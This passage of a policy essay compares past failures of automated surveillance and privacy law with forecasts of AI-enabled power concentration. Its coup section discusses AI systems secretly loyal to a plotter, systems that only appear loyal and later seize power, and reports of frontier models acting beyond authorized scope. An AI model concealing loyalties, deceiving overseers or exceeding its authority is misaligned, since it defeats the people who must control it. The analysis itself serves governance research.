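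Before Robodebt, officials investigated mismatches themselves, often by asking employers. Under Robodebt, people had to find old payslips to show that they owed nothing, which let the government raise its caseload from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. A federal judge found in 2021 that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. The Royal Commission that reported on the scheme in 2023 called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and found that it had cost the government more than it saved.

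In one sense Robodebt worked as designed, because the software calculated the averages and sent out the letters. Lawyers inside the government had warned early on that averaging was not a legal basis for a debt, so the officials who chose the method and kept using it were at fault.

The Dutch childcare-benefit affair also involved both software and people. The tax authority often made parents repay a whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for risk, and officials reviewed those with high scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model counted the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and that the officials got no explanation for a family's high score.

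Early estimates were that the authority had wrongly pursued about 26,000 parents. Many fell into debt, and some lost their homes. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The model was only part of the cause. Investigators also treated all parents who used certain childminding agencies as suspects, and for years the courts accepted a rule that a small mistake could cost a family its entire benefit. Without that rule, a bad risk score would have led to a letter and perhaps a small repayment.

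Facial recognition harms fewer people, but the harm to each can be severe. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at his home, in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. The software had matched his old driving licence photograph to a poor image from the shop's camera. Williams was innocent but spent about 30 hours in custody. Detroit's police chief said that year that if his officers used the software alone, they would fail to solve the case 95 to 97 per cent of the time. In 2024 the city paid Williams $300,000 and agreed that its police would not arrest people based only on a facial-recognition match.

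*The Washington Post* had counted at least eight such wrongful arrests in the United States by January 2025. Journalists have since found more, including that of Trevis Williams in New York, who was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. These arrests are few compared with the many searches police run, but the true number is probably higher, because nobody keeps an official tally and a suspect may never learn that the case began with a computer match.

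Police often try to confirm a facial recognition match by showing the suspect's picture to a witness. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the software searches millions of photographs for the person who looks most like the one on camera. If it finds the wrong person, the witness may well choose that person too, because of the same resemblance. Twins cause the same problem in record linkage.

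In these cases, inaccurate systems still gave their owners power, as the AI Now Institute would expect. The Australian and Dutch governments collected money that people did not owe, and the Detroit police locked up an innocent man. Inaccuracy can even make an agency harder to resist, because following every rule doesn't protect people from false accusations.

The agencies that owned the systems eventually faced consequences too, including court settlements, public inquiries and, in the Netherlands, the fall of a government. But this took years and depended on courts and newspapers that the agencies did not control. A government without independent courts and newspapers could keep a faulty system running much longer.

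### Evidence that surveillance can work

The best evidence that surveillance can achieve its purpose, despite these failures, comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared local governments' purchases of facial-recognition systems with news reports of protests. After unrest in an area, the police there bought more of this technology.

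It is hard to tell whether the purchases then reduced unrest, because the places that buy most often have the most unrest to begin with. The economists dealt with this by using the weather, which the police can't control and which affects how likely people are to protest. They found that fine weather led to less unrest in areas that had already bought more facial recognition, and concluded that the technology did help local governments suppress protest.

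The study has limits. Although police cannot control the weather, they decide what to buy, so areas that invested heavily in facial recognition may have become stricter in other ways at the same time. News reports also miss protests that nobody is allowed to write about. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that these systems are only for show.

Deterring protest doesn't require very accurate cameras either. Someone who thinks there is a fair chance that the police will recognize her may stay at home, which makes the protest smaller whether or not the software would have identified her. A wrong match may even add to the fear. A system meant to keep people off the streets can therefore succeed despite many mistakes that would count as failures in a system meant to catch burglars.

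The base-rate problem also shrinks when a government is looking for something common. The government in Amodei's forecast, for example, wants a list of dissenters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2 million out of 10 million people are dissenters, and that the system catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. Its false-flag rate is 50 times as high as in the earlier example, yet about 83 per cent of its flags would be right, because it would flag 1.9 million dissenters and 400,000 other people. That would be accurate enough for a government willing to punish 400,000 loyal citizens by mistake.

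### Would AI obey the people planning a coup?

Coup plotters can tolerate fewer mistakes than a welfare agency can. If the agency sends a wrong bill, someone else has to deal with it, but a general whose robots don't carry out his orders during a coup may go to prison. Forecasts in which a small group takes over with an AI workforce therefore depend much more on the system doing what its owner wants.

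Forethought argues in its paper that the danger exists whether or not developers solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. If they solve it, a leader could make the systems loyal to himself. If they fail without realizing it, he might stage a coup with systems that only appear loyal, and the coup could succeed until the systems took power for themselves. Forethought concedes that people are less likely to attempt a coup with obviously misaligned systems.

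In a 2025 interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, one of the paper's authors, says he thinks a president who knew that his AI was misaligned would be unwise to give it control of a robot army. He accepts the implication that the risk of a coup would rise if everyone knew that developers had solved misalignment. Research that makes AI systems do what people want could therefore also make them more useful to a plotter.

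Davidson also argues that a plotter doesn't need every system to be loyal. If 10 per cent of an army's AI systems secretly obeyed him and the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis, he could win. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains military coups as a contest over expectations. Few soldiers want to fight their own side, so most go along with whoever seems certain to win. Plotters therefore seize the radio station and announce that they are in charge, and a small force can succeed if nobody contradicts them.

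Davidson's figure shows that a plot could survive a lot of disloyalty, but only if the other 90 per cent of systems stand aside. They would do so only if their designers had built them that way. Human soldiers hesitate because they can't tell what their comrades think, but an army could build its robots to defend the lawful government when orders conflict. The tenth loyal to the plotters would then be badly outnumbered.

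Secret loyalty is harder to achieve than open loyalty because the systems must hide it from everyone else until the coup. Suppose 10,000 copies of a secretly loyal model are at work, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of giving itself away before then. The probability that at least one copy exposes the plot is about 63 per cent.

Copies of the same model share the same weights and tend to make the same mistakes, so a flaw might appear in all of them or none. That could help a plotter, since 10,000 identical copies are less likely than 10,000 soldiers to include one that refuses to take part. It also helps the people testing the system, because a test that exposes loyalty to the plotter in one copy should expose it in the others.

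Present systems are less obedient than these scenarios require. In 2026 AI developers reported that some of their frontier models had sometimes acted outside the scope the developers had authorized. These companies trained the models, employed specialists to study their behaviour and had strong commercial reasons to keep them under control. A president or general who wanted a system loyal to him would have no obvious way to control it better, and much less chance to practise.

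Yet this evidence is less reassuring than it seems, because a model may exceed its authority by pursuing its task too aggressively. That would worry a company that wants the task done within limits, but a plotter may care little about limits as long as the system pursues his goal. Forethought's paper recommends that developers train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, but these safeguards also rely on obedience, and a model that sometimes ignores its limits might ignore them too.

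AI systems may also become much more reliable. Customers pay for models that follow instructions, and most of the coup scenarios involve systems far more capable than those of 2026. It would be a mistake to assume that the faults of current models are permanent, as it would have been in 1979 to assume that the FBI's files could never improve. But those files improved slowly, even though Congress, the FBI and the states all wanted complete records and the files' managers could check each entry against a court file. It is harder to check whether an AI system will follow an illegal order in a crisis that has never happened.

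How much a system's errors weaken a forecast depends on whom they harm. AI surveillance and automated decisions about benefits, loans or suspects can concentrate power despite many errors, because most of the harm falls on people other than those in power. The openly loyal army in Forethought's scenario would have to be more dependable, because its failure would hurt the leader himself, though he could test it first on smaller orders, such as clearing a protest. A secretly loyal army would have to be more dependable still, and he would have far fewer chances to test it, so it is the less likely route to a coup.

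The assumption matters most to MacAskill and Moorhouse's suggestion that a regime could last for a very long time by storing a perfectly loyal model and copying it. Copying the model would also copy any flaw the regime had failed to notice. The copies would also have to stay loyal in situations nobody foresaw when training the original, and a single serious failure might be enough to end the regime.

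## How long do early policy victories last?

Laws and company pledges can also fail to work as designed, sometimes decades after the people who fought for them thought the matter was settled. Some critics of the National Data Center knew their victory was fragile, and by 1971 Miller was calling it Pyrrhic. Congress was less careful, building its privacy laws around the record systems of the early 1970s and never setting up an agency to enforce them.

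### From a committee's principles to the Privacy Act

In 1972 the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare asked a committee to study automated files on people. Its members included Miller and Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. Willis Ware, a colleague of Paul Baran's at RAND, chaired it by the time it reported in 1973. According to the committee's report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, most members probably felt no urgency at first. They changed their minds after hearing from more than 100 witnesses.

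The committee proposed five principles. Nobody should keep a secret system of records about people. People should be able to find out what a record contains and how an organization uses it, and to correct it. An organization that collects information for one purpose should not use it for another without the person's consent. It should also make sure its data are reliable and take precautions against their misuse. The committee wanted Congress to put these principles into a code for all automated personal data systems, public and private, backed by criminal penalties and civil remedies.

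Its members also thought that linking scattered records into a dossier was harder than most people realized, but they saw the Social Security number becoming a universal identifier and wanted to stop that. They wrote that there was a strong case for discouraging linkage until the law contained strong safeguards.

Congress passed the Privacy Act in December 1974, and it covered only federal agencies. The act lets people see and correct their records, requires agencies to announce the record systems they keep, and normally forbids them to disclose a record without the person's written consent. Barnes and Bernstein (2026), in *The “Routine Use” Exception in the Privacy Act of 1974*, explain two of the act's dozen or so exceptions that people often confuse. One lets officials inside an agency see a record that they need for their duties. The other lets an agency disclose a record to outsiders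 as a "routine use" if the new purpose is compatible with the original one and the agency has first published a notice. The routine use exception came from the House bill and entered the act in the final compromise, according to EPIC's *The Privacy Act of 1974*. The Association of Public Data Users calls it a "policy escape valve", but points out that a published routine use also binds the agency to its wording.

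The HEW committee had wanted people to consent before an organization used their information for a new purpose. Under the act, an agency could often publish a notice instead. The Senate had wanted a permanent privacy commission, but the compromise created a temporary study commission. Oversight went to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and Ruggles had asked OMB's predecessor to establish the National Data Center. The act also limited the government's power to demand Social Security numbers, but only two years later Congress let states require them for taxes, welfare and driving licences.

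### The rules for matching

HEW started Project Match in 1977, four years after its own committee had advised against linkage. According to Ortiz's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* (2022), agencies normally justified such matches as a routine use. OMB issued guidelines for matching in 1979 and revised them in 1982 without asking for public comment. By 1988 a House committee knew of no computer match that the Privacy Act's limits on disclosure had prevented.

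The 1974 act may have deterred agencies from creating a single merged file, but it did little to stop them from comparing separate ones. The League of Women Voters, which sued over SAVE, says the privacy laws kept agencies from pooling their data until 2025, but the House committee's finding suggests that this overstates the act's effect.

The 1988 act on computer matching addressed some of the harm. It required agencies to do a cost-benefit analysis of each match and get approval from an internal board. Before cutting off anyone's benefits, an agency had to verify the match's findings and give the person a chance to contest them. That rule would have greatly helped the Australians who received Robodebt letters.

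But the act regulates matches that other laws already allow, and only those involving federal benefits or federal employees. Voter registration involves neither, so the act as worded doesn't seem to cover checks of voters' citizenship. It also exempts many matches made for law enforcement, intelligence or tax collection.

### Consolidation by order

President Trump went much further in *Executive Order 14243*, signed on 20 March 2025. He told agency heads to give designated officials "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records" to find waste, fraud and abuse. The order explicitly included "consolidation" of those records. Agencies had 30 days to withdraw or change guidance that hindered this access or consolidation. Trump also wanted "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money, even if a private company stored it.

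The order applied only as far as the law allowed, so the Privacy Act remained in force. Most of the lawsuits since then have been about whether officials obeyed the Act. In the SAVE case, for instance, a judge set aside the new system in June 2026, and the Supreme Court let it run again in September while the appeal continued. The same plaintiffs allege that Homeland Security has built a "Data Lake" combining immigration files with tax, health, labour and voter records, according to CREW's *Lawsuit challenges Trump administration’s illegal national citizenship database*. CREW represents the plaintiffs, so this is one side's account.

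In October 2026 the judge in the SAVE case, Sparkle Sooknanan, also ruled against a project to pass states' voter records to an investigative branch of Homeland Security. The Justice Department had asked states for the records and sued many that refused. By then it had lost at least 23 of these lawsuits in district courts, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Trump pressed states for info on millions of voters in the midterms* (2026).

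The federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) lost a similar case that month. Between 20 January and 6 March 2025, it had given 20 people working with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, access to at least 14 of its systems. According to MeriTalk's *Judge Rules OPM Violated Privacy Act by Giving DOGE Broad Access*, nearly all the permissions were at administrator level, and some DOGE staff received such access before finishing the mandatory privacy training. The systems held records on tens of millions of current, former and prospective federal workers.

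On 20 October 2026 Judge Denise Cote ruled that OPM had broken the Privacy Act by giving DOGE access to employee records, because OPM had shown no need for the access. OPM's own investigation found no sign that anyone had copied the plaintiffs' data out of its systems. FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* reports that many of the DOGE staff had already left the government and that Cote had yet to decide on a remedy. Her final ruling came 21 months after the access began, although she had issued a preliminary order against OPM in June 2025.

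### Five ways a settlement erodes

The privacy laws show five ways in which a settlement can erode while its main text stays in place.

Early victories are most often weakened by exceptions. In *Menard v. Mitchell* (1971), brought by a man who spent nine years trying to clear his arrest from the FBI's files, a federal judge ruled that the bureau could not give arrest records to private employers, and the FBI stopped. That September, Senator Alan Bible added a provision to a spending bill that allowed the practice again, and President Nixon signed it. *A More Perfect Privacy* (Citron, 2024) describes a later exception, from 2003, when the FBI exempted its National Crime Information Center from the Privacy Act's accuracy requirements. Congressional researchers had found many incomplete records in that system in 1979. The system alarmed both parties in the 1970s, but Citron finds it relatively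 uncontroversial today.

A new technique can also fall outside a ban. Opponents stopped a central file, but agencies could match separate files instead. The 1988 act regulated "computerized" comparisons without defining which methods that included, and agencies disagreed about which of their checks the law covered. When Congress's audit office asked OMB to clarify its guidance, OMB replied in 2017 that the existing guidance was sufficient.

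Sometimes a law forbids one actor to do something, and a different actor does it instead. The Senate's version of the 1988 act would have covered private organizations, but the House removed them. Ortiz notes that agencies can therefore match their records against commercial data with varying degrees of protection. LexisNexis was the subject of a House hearing in 2022 over sales of personal data to federal police, and in 2026 the government used its records to check California's voters.

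Emergencies can undo a rule faster. In 1942 Congress suspended the confidentiality of the census for the duration of the war. The Census Bureau helped the Army locate neighbourhoods where Japanese Americans lived, and in 1943 it gave the Treasury Department the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The historians Margo Anderson and William Seltzer published evidence of the disclosure to the Treasury in 2007. In 1968 a Census Bureau official wrote that there had never been a scandal over misused records, but part of the reason was that the public didn't know about that disclosure. In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorized wiretaps without the warrants required by the surveillance law that Congress had passed in 1978 after Church's inquiry.

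A law can go unenforced without any change to its text. A 1995 statute ended OMB's reports to Congress on matching programmes, and Ortiz found no central list of the programmes still running. In the OPM case, the office already had adequate rules, but its officials did not follow them. Cote wrote that "even the most rigorous procedures cannot secure compliance by those willing to disregard them".

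### AI policy since 2023

Settlements on AI have often changed within two or three years.

| Settlement | When it began | What changed | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Joe Biden's executive order on AI | 30 October 2023 | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 | Under 15 months |
| Senate vote against a moratorium on state AI laws | 1 July 2025 | Trump signed an order against such laws on 11 December 2025 | Just over 5 months |
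| Start date for the European Union's (EU's) high-risk duties | 1 August 2024, when the AI Act came into force | An amendment postponing the duties came into force on 27 July 2026 | Just under 2 years |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | 19 September 2023 | A new policy without the pledge took effect on 24 February 2026 | 29 months |
| New Orleans ban on police facial recognition | December 2020 | The city council loosened it in July 2022 | 19 months |
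| Virginia ban on local police use of facial recognition | 1 July 2021 | A new state law allowed it under conditions from 1 July 2022 | 12 months |

The table includes only settlements that weakened, so it can't show how long a typical one lasts. It does show that the list of five omits open repeal. On his first day back in office, Trump repealed Biden's order, which had required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests. Open repeal is the easiest way to undo a settlement when one person can do it, and much of AI policy consists of orders and promises that one president or company can withdraw.

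On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as a way for the firms to police themselves. The accord is voluntary, so it would be at least as easy to abandon as the earlier order.

Anthropic also changed its own rule. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. That August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It can still choose to pause, but the new policy lets it continue when competition makes pausing hardest, which is when the earlier promise would have mattered most.

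The EU's delay is a milder case. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that they would now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028. Legislators had a practical reason to wait, because the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late. The amendment that postponed the duties also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. But a law that has been postponed once is easier to postpone again, especially when companies have not yet spent money on complying with it.

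Congress declined to block state AI laws, but President Trump later moved against them by executive order. The House narrowly passed a ten-year moratorium on such laws in May 2025, and the Senate struck it from the budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Trump's December order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous.

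A president can't repeal a state law by order, however, so the Senate vote still mattered. Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. WXXI News reported in October that New York's comparable law was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Nobody can yet tell how long these laws will last. California's law may also miss some powerful models that use a newer technique, extra computation when they answer, because its threshold counts only the computation used to train them.

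New Orleans combined several of the five ways. In 2022 its council made an exception that let police look for particular suspects in violent crimes. *The Washington Post* reported in May 2025 that a private group with more than 200 cameras had for about two years been sending officers live alerts when its software recognized a wanted person. The police had not bought the system, and nobody had enforced the council's limits on it. The police chief had suspended the alerts in April. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, but the *Post* found in 2024 that officers had asked other forces at least five times to run searches for them.

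None of these changes followed a clear emergency. Hadshar's scenario depends on one, though, since fear of losing to China leads the American government to put AI development under a secret council.

The Privacy Act compares well with Biden's order in some ways. No president can revoke the act alone, so officials have had to work around it for half a century, and federal workers could still use it to win a case in 2026. After Biden's order was revoked in January 2025, no company could lose a case for breaking it.

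### Settlements that lasted

The National Data Center still does not exist, more than half a century after Gallagher's subcommittee recommended postponing it. The political careers of everyone involved have ended since then. However, linked files now do some of what people feared the center would do.

Census confidentiality is a better test because people have tried to get around it. Confidentiality returned after the wartime powers lapsed in 1947. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that investigators could demand a company's own copy of its census form, and Congress banned this the following year. In 2010 the Justice Department concluded that the Patriot Act did not override census confidentiality. A census employee who discloses someone's answers can go to prison for up to five years.

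Illinois has kept a strong rule for private companies since 2008. They need consent before collecting a person's fingerprints or face scan, and people can sue them for breaking the law. Facebook settled one such case for $650 million. In 2024, legislators reduced the damages available but kept the consent rule and the right to sue.

In each case, somebody with the power to defend the settlement had a continuing reason to do so. The Census Bureau needs people to answer its questions and would damage its work by betraying them. The agencies of the 1960s did not want to give up their tapes. In Illinois, people whose rights a company has violated can earn money by enforcing the law, and so can their lawyers. OMB had no comparable stake in limiting computer matching, which saved the government money.

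The rules that lasted are also fairly easy to apply. A census employee either disclosed somebody's answers or did not, whereas people can argue for years about whether two purposes are compatible. In all three cases, changing the rule openly would also require a legislature. But Congress suspended census confidentiality in 1942, so even a rule with all these advantages can fail when a legislature is frightened enough. Three cases are also too few to prove that these features made the rules last.

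### Defeats are not permanent either

Some people made the opposite mistake and treated an early defeat as final. Church warned of an abyss with no way back. Senator Sam Ervin, who led the Senate's work on privacy, warned in 1974 that once complex new data systems went into operation "it is too late to correct our mistakes". His urgency was reasonable, because an agency that depends on a system will fight to keep it. But 11 years after Project Match, Congress added protections for people caught in computer matches, and OPM took away the DOGE staff's access after the workers sued.

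AI policy has already had reversals of this kind. On 29 September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the safety of large AI models. Exactly a year later he signed a narrower law that now applies to the largest developers. A prediction that state regulation would fail, made after the veto or after the House passed a moratorium on it in May 2025, would have been wrong within months.

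A forecast should therefore allow for change in both directions and name the people who would have to bring it about. A bad law still matters even if it is later repealed, because people who lose their jobs or their votes under it may get nothing back.

### Do AI forecasts assume that safeguards will hold?

Forecasts of AI-driven power concentration mostly don't assume that early safeguards will last. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect leaders to press for AI systems that obey them and not only the law. Amodei fears that new tools will bypass the safeguards that stop democracies from turning their armed forces on their own people. Kulveit and colleagues describe human influence fading without anyone repealing existing protections, because institutions need people less and less.

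Narayanan and Kapoor's more hopeful forecast depends more on safeguards lasting, since they expect regulators and professional rules to keep adoption slow. But the OPM case shows that an agency can drop its usual caution quickly when the people in charge want it to. OPM had long-established procedures, yet it gave outsiders sweeping powers over its systems in under seven weeks, and some of its own database administrators temporarily lost access. Granting access takes much less time than replacing a workforce with AI, so the case doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable.

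Proposals come closer to repeating the old mistake. Forethought's precautions against an AI-enabled coup include auditing models, training them to obey the law and buying military AI from several suppliers. These precautions would have to stay in place until AI surpassed human experts, and then for as long as such systems existed. The head of state they restrain would often be best placed to weaken them. For example, he could exempt classified systems from the audits or use an emergency to justify buying all military AI from one supplier.

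Training a model to obey the law may last longer than a written policy, because a president can't revoke it with a signature. However, developers replace their models often, and someone could leave the safeguard out of any new one. The history of the census suggests that the people who check for the safeguard should be people who would suffer if it lapsed and who could sue on their own. Rival suppliers might qualify, since each would lose business if the government turned to a single company.

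MacAskill and Moorhouse run a greater risk of overestimating how long early victories last, because they think a regime that wins control with AI might keep it for a very long time. Their reason is that the regime could store a copy of a loyal model, which earlier regimes couldn't do. Some of the other advantages they describe are weaker. For example, a leading company that built solar farms on the high seas while the law was unclear would depend on other countries continuing to respect its claim, and those countries could change the law later.

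## Were the mainframe-era forecasts wrong, or only early?

The US government never built the National Data Center, but by 2026 it was checking millions of voters against linked federal records. Whether the center's 1966 critics were wrong or only early depends on which part of their forecast is judged. The linked records could show that they were right but early. However, they predicted one giant file, and sixty years later there still isn't one.

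### Scoring an old forecast

A forecast about technology and power can have five parts: the mechanism (why something will happen), the actor (who will do it), the form (what shape it will take), the date (when it will happen by) and the condition (what has to happen first). In Gallagher's warning about the data center, the mechanism was the pressure on officials to keep adding records to a convenient store. The actor was the federal government, the form was a single computer center, and the condition was that the government built one. He gave no date beyond "as the years roll by".

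A scorer who has separated the parts can choose among five verdicts:

- Right: the predicted thing happened by the deadline, through the predicted mechanism.
- Premature: it happened through that mechanism, but after the deadline.
- Wrong: the deadline passed and it hasn't happened, or it happened for some other reason.
- Self-defeating: it didn't happen because people acted on the warning.
- Untestable: nobody can say what would count as its happening, or the condition never arose.

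Most of the arguments are about the actor and the form, because a forecaster can get both wrong and still describe what happened to people. It is fairer to score such a forecast twice, once on form (whether the actor and machinery matched his description) and once on substance (whether people suffered the predicted effect, whoever caused it). The scorer should write down the substance before looking at the outcome, since it is easy afterwards to state it so broadly that almost anything would satisfy it.

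*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) describes a "clairvoyance test" for whether a question is clear enough to score. A question passes if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it meant. The researchers had asked experts how likely each of various countries was to declare officially that it had nuclear weapons, backed by at least one verifiable test explosion.

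RAND's 1964 forecast that a "central data storage facility with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991 fails this test. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, asks what would count as wide access. Given the growth of the internet, the forecast came true in different decades depending on whether the phrase means access for thousands, millions or billions of people.

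Hedges cause a similar problem. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock et al., 2014) points out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9. Most of the warnings about the data center contained this kind of "might".

### Why "not yet" can rescue any forecast

Waiting can't disprove a forecast that has no date. Even when a forecast has a date, the forecaster can defend it afterwards by saying that only the timing was off.

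The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied how experts use this excuse. Over almost 20 years, he collected about 28,000 predictions from about 280 experts, who did barely better than guessing, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts typically chose among three outcomes, so Tetlock could tell who had been wrong.

In work published in 1998 and 1999, Tetlock also went back to experts after their deadlines had passed. Some had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years. They tended to say they had almost been right, because the hardliners' coup of 1991 had nearly succeeded. Others said the event they had predicted would still happen eventually. Tetlock identified five such defences. Experts used more of them when they had been more confident, and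 those who relied on them tended to stay as confident as before. Experts who were wrong but didn't use these defences lowered their confidence.

Tetlock warned against treating every defence of a failed forecast as an excuse, because some may be true. The 1991 Soviet coup attempt, for example, did take place. But experts who can always say that a forecast almost came true, or hasn't come true yet, don't have to learn from their mistakes.

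One remedy is to decide in advance how late an event can be before the forecast counts as wrong. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, counted a forecast as a success if the event came within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. Manley Irwin forecast in 1966 that data centres would sell computing power to the public within ten years, so by this rule it had to happen between 1973 and 1979. Amazon began renting out processing over the internet in 2006. If that is when the computer utility arrived, Irwin's forecast was off by 30 years.

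He still deserves more credit than someone whose prediction never came true. But nobody could have given him that credit in 1990, so an overdue forecast should be called wrong until the event happens, and only then premature.

### What quiet years do to a forecast

Waiting also affects how likely a danger is to be real. Suppose that someone gives a danger a probability *p* of being real. If it isn't real, it never arrives. If it is, it arrives at a steady rate *r* a year, so the chance of seeing *t* quiet years first is e^(−*rt*). After *t* quiet years, the probability that the danger is real has fallen to

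*p*e^(−*rt*) / (*p*e^(−*rt*) + 1 − *p*).

If *p* is 0.5 and the average wait is 20 years, *r* is 0.05, and the probability falls to about 27 per cent after 20 quiet years and about 5 per cent after 60. The table shows how much these results depend on what the person believed at the start.

| Quiet years | 50% at first, average wait 20 years | 50% at first, average wait 100 years | 90% at first, average wait 20 years |
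|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27% | 45% | 77% |
| 40 | 12% | 40% | 55% |
| 60 | 5% | 35% | 31% |

Someone who expects the danger to take a century on average can reasonably stay worried after 60 years without it. But a forecaster who defends the early alarm by saying "not yet" is in effect admitting that it was exaggerated. With an average wait of 100 years, the chance that the danger would arrive in the first decade was only about 5 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent for an average wait of 20 years.

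People also find it hard to judge how a small yearly risk accumulates. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year. Some people add the yearly risks and get 100 per cent for a century, while others average them and get 1 per cent. The correct figure is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4 per cent. So even if the risk is real, there is more than a one in three chance of a century without a nuclear war, and about a 90 per cent chance of a decade without one.

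The formula assumes that people would notice the danger if it arrived, but they might not. For example, anyone in the 1960s counting the years since the last breach of census confidentiality would have started from the wrong date, because they didn't know about the Census Bureau's wartime disclosure to the Treasury.

It also assumes that the rate stays the same. If precautions halve the rate in the main example, 20 quiet years lower the probability to 38 per cent instead of 27, because the quiet may be due to the precautions. And if the danger needs a technology that doesn't exist yet, the years before its invention shouldn't count. A forecaster who named the technology beforehand can fairly ask for patience on these grounds, but the argument is suspicious if he thought of it after the deadline.

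How long the fears of 1966 went unrealized depends on the fear. Agencies began searching one another's records for people to investigate only 11 years later, when Project Match started in 1977, but by 2026, after 60 years, there was still no single federal file on everybody.

### Five claims from the 1960s

The table shows how an observer might have scored five claims at three dates. Packard and Gallagher gave no deadlines, so the table uses 1984, the year in Orwell's title, as their deadline.

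| Claim | What the observer scores | 1984 | 2004 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 1964: a central data store with wide access is in use between 1971 and 1991 | Form or substance | Untestable | Untestable | Untestable |
| Irwin, 1966: data centres sell computing power to the public within ten years | Form or substance | Wrong | Wrong | Premature |
| Packard, 1966: those who run the computers gain control over people whose records are in them | Form: officials run one merged file | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
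| | Substance: computerized records give organizations a stronger hold over people | Right | Right | Right |
| Gallagher, 1966: a federal data centre turns into a store of dossiers | Form: the centre itself | Self-defeating? | Self-defeating? | Self-defeating? |
| | Substance: agencies use records to investigate people who supplied them for another purpose | Right | Right | Right |
| Gallagher, 1967: unelected officials with the data hold more real power than elected ones | Form or substance | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

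The main reason to score Packard and Gallagher as right on substance by 1984 is Project Match, which would have taken far too much work by hand. The evidence was much thinner then than in 2026, after Texas counties had removed voters flagged by SAVE. An observer in 1984 might also have expected the Privacy Act to stop such matching.

If the government finishes the national list of adult citizens that President Trump ordered in 2026, Packard's forecast of a central file will look more than 40 years early rather than wrong, though the list would hold much less information than the file he described.

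Gallagher's 1967 claim that elected officials would lose power to a bureaucratic elite does badly on either test. In the 42 cities, computing mostly strengthened whoever was already in charge, and most councils kept the influence they had. In 2025 an elected president ordered agencies to open their records to officials he trusted. Restating the claim as "power moves from legislatures to the executive" would make it fit the evidence better, but it would also change the substance of what Gallagher predicted.

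### Did the warnings prevent the outcome?

The table has question marks because nobody can know how the 1960s would have gone without Gallagher's hearings. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, calls counterfactual history the "elusive control group" in policy debates. A doctor testing a drug can compare patients who took it with patients who didn't, but we can't compare the United States of 1966 with one that never held the hearings.

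The warnings can have prevented the large integrated centre Ruggles wanted only if the government would have built it without them. If the chance of that was 30 per cent, the chance that the warnings prevented it is at most 30 per cent. The figure is only a guess, but a low one seems reasonable because the centre had so few supporters.

The Budget Bureau could, however, have started a small centre by copying Dunn's 9,000 tapes without asking Congress. Schultze's promise to Gallagher to take no further action is therefore good evidence that the warnings delayed the small centre, but weaker evidence about whether the bureau would ever have gone on to build the larger one.

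The forecast that the government was about to create a store of dossiers was self-defeating if the outcry stopped it. The forecast that a government statistical centre would turn into a store of dossiers can't be tested in the United States, because the centre was never built. Gallagher's success at preventing the centre is not evidence for or against his view of what it would have become.

Denmark provides a rough test of the second claim, though it is much smaller than the United States and has different laws and politics. It gave its residents numbers in a central register in 1968, and in 1981 its statistical office conducted a census entirely by linking official registers. The office takes in identifiable records from other agencies but doesn't send them back for use in individual cases, which suggests that a statistical centre need not become an intelligence file. But Danish welfare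 authorities have used the same identity numbers to match records and look for fraud, so Gallagher was arguably right about the government, if not about its statisticians.

A comparison within the United States helps a little in judging whether the warnings worked. Critics concentrated on the proposed federal centre and said less about credit bureaus or agencies matching separate files. The government never built the centre, while credit bureaus and file matching grew. One would expect this if the warnings worked, but also if they made no difference, since lenders paid for credit reports and agencies saved money by matching files, whereas few people wanted the centre enough to fight for it.

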